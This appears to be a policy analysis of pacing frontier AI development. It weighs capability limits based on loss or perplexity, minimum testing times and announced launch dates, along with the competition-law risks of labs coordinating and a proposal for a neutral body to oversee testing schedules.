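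On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a broader proposal to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

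Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve science problems. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable.

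Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined benchmark index rose about 52% as fast as for the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity alone could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because labs that couldn't lower perplexity would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

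A capability limit would do little about the timing of ordinary launches, because two labs with models below the limit could still rush to release first. It would do more to prevent surprise jumps in capability, since a rival's next model couldn't go far past the limit if everyone complied. It could also make long delays less damaging, because a lab that stopped to improve its safeguards wouldn't fall a full generation behind. But labs might rush to prove their safeguards if the first to do so could move past the limit first.

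| Measure | Would it reduce surprise? | Would it lower B's cost of delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch date | Yes, in timing, if A keeps to it | No, and it may cost B sales sooner |
| Confidential notice | No | No, but evaluators can prepare |
| Minimum testing time | No | Yes, until the minimum ends |
| Capability limit | Partly, in capability | Partly, for labs near the limit |

Labs could combine public launch dates with a minimum testing time. The minimum would make announcing dates less dangerous, because a rival that learned the date couldn't respond by cutting its tests to a few days.

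### Sharing dates under competition law

Labs would risk breaking competition law if they tried to reduce racing by privately telling each other their launch dates. US and EU law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and companies compete partly by launching sooner. If one lab told a rival that it would release nothing until October, the rival could delay an improvement or keep its prices high. An agreement that neither would launch before October would be even harder to defend.

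An agreement between AI labs on testing may break competition law even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept as a defence the claim that competition itself was harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A testing agreement would have a better defence because it would aim to raise safety rather than limit it. But the carmakers' case shows that an agreement about technology can break the law even if it doesn't mention prices.

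Public announcements usually carry less legal risk, because customers also need to know when a product is coming. They could still cause trouble if labs used them to negotiate, for example by announcing that they would delay if others did. Capability limits raise the same concern. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as labs individually committing to common limits, which is easier to defend than a contract between them. But separate commitments could still look like coordination if they followed private discussions. OpenAI has said it will work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and the legal risk would be greater without that support.

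Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics of pacing also worry that limits would protect the leading companies. A minimum testing time could do this if only large labs could afford the required tests. Regulators could reduce the problem by applying the minimum only to models with dangerous capabilities and by paying for some of the outside testing.

A regulator could set the minimum, so that labs would be obeying a rule instead of agreeing with each other. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for such a law. Before one exists, labs could ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement.

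A neutral body could then run the system without disclosing any lab's plans. Each lab would separately tell it when the final model was ready and when it hoped to launch. The body would confirm that testing had lasted long enough and publish its length only after the release. Staff who handled one lab's schedule would need to stay away from its rivals' schedules, and the body would need enough evaluators that a busy month didn't reveal a coming launch. B would still not know when A would launch, but neither lab could get ahead by testing for less than the minimum.
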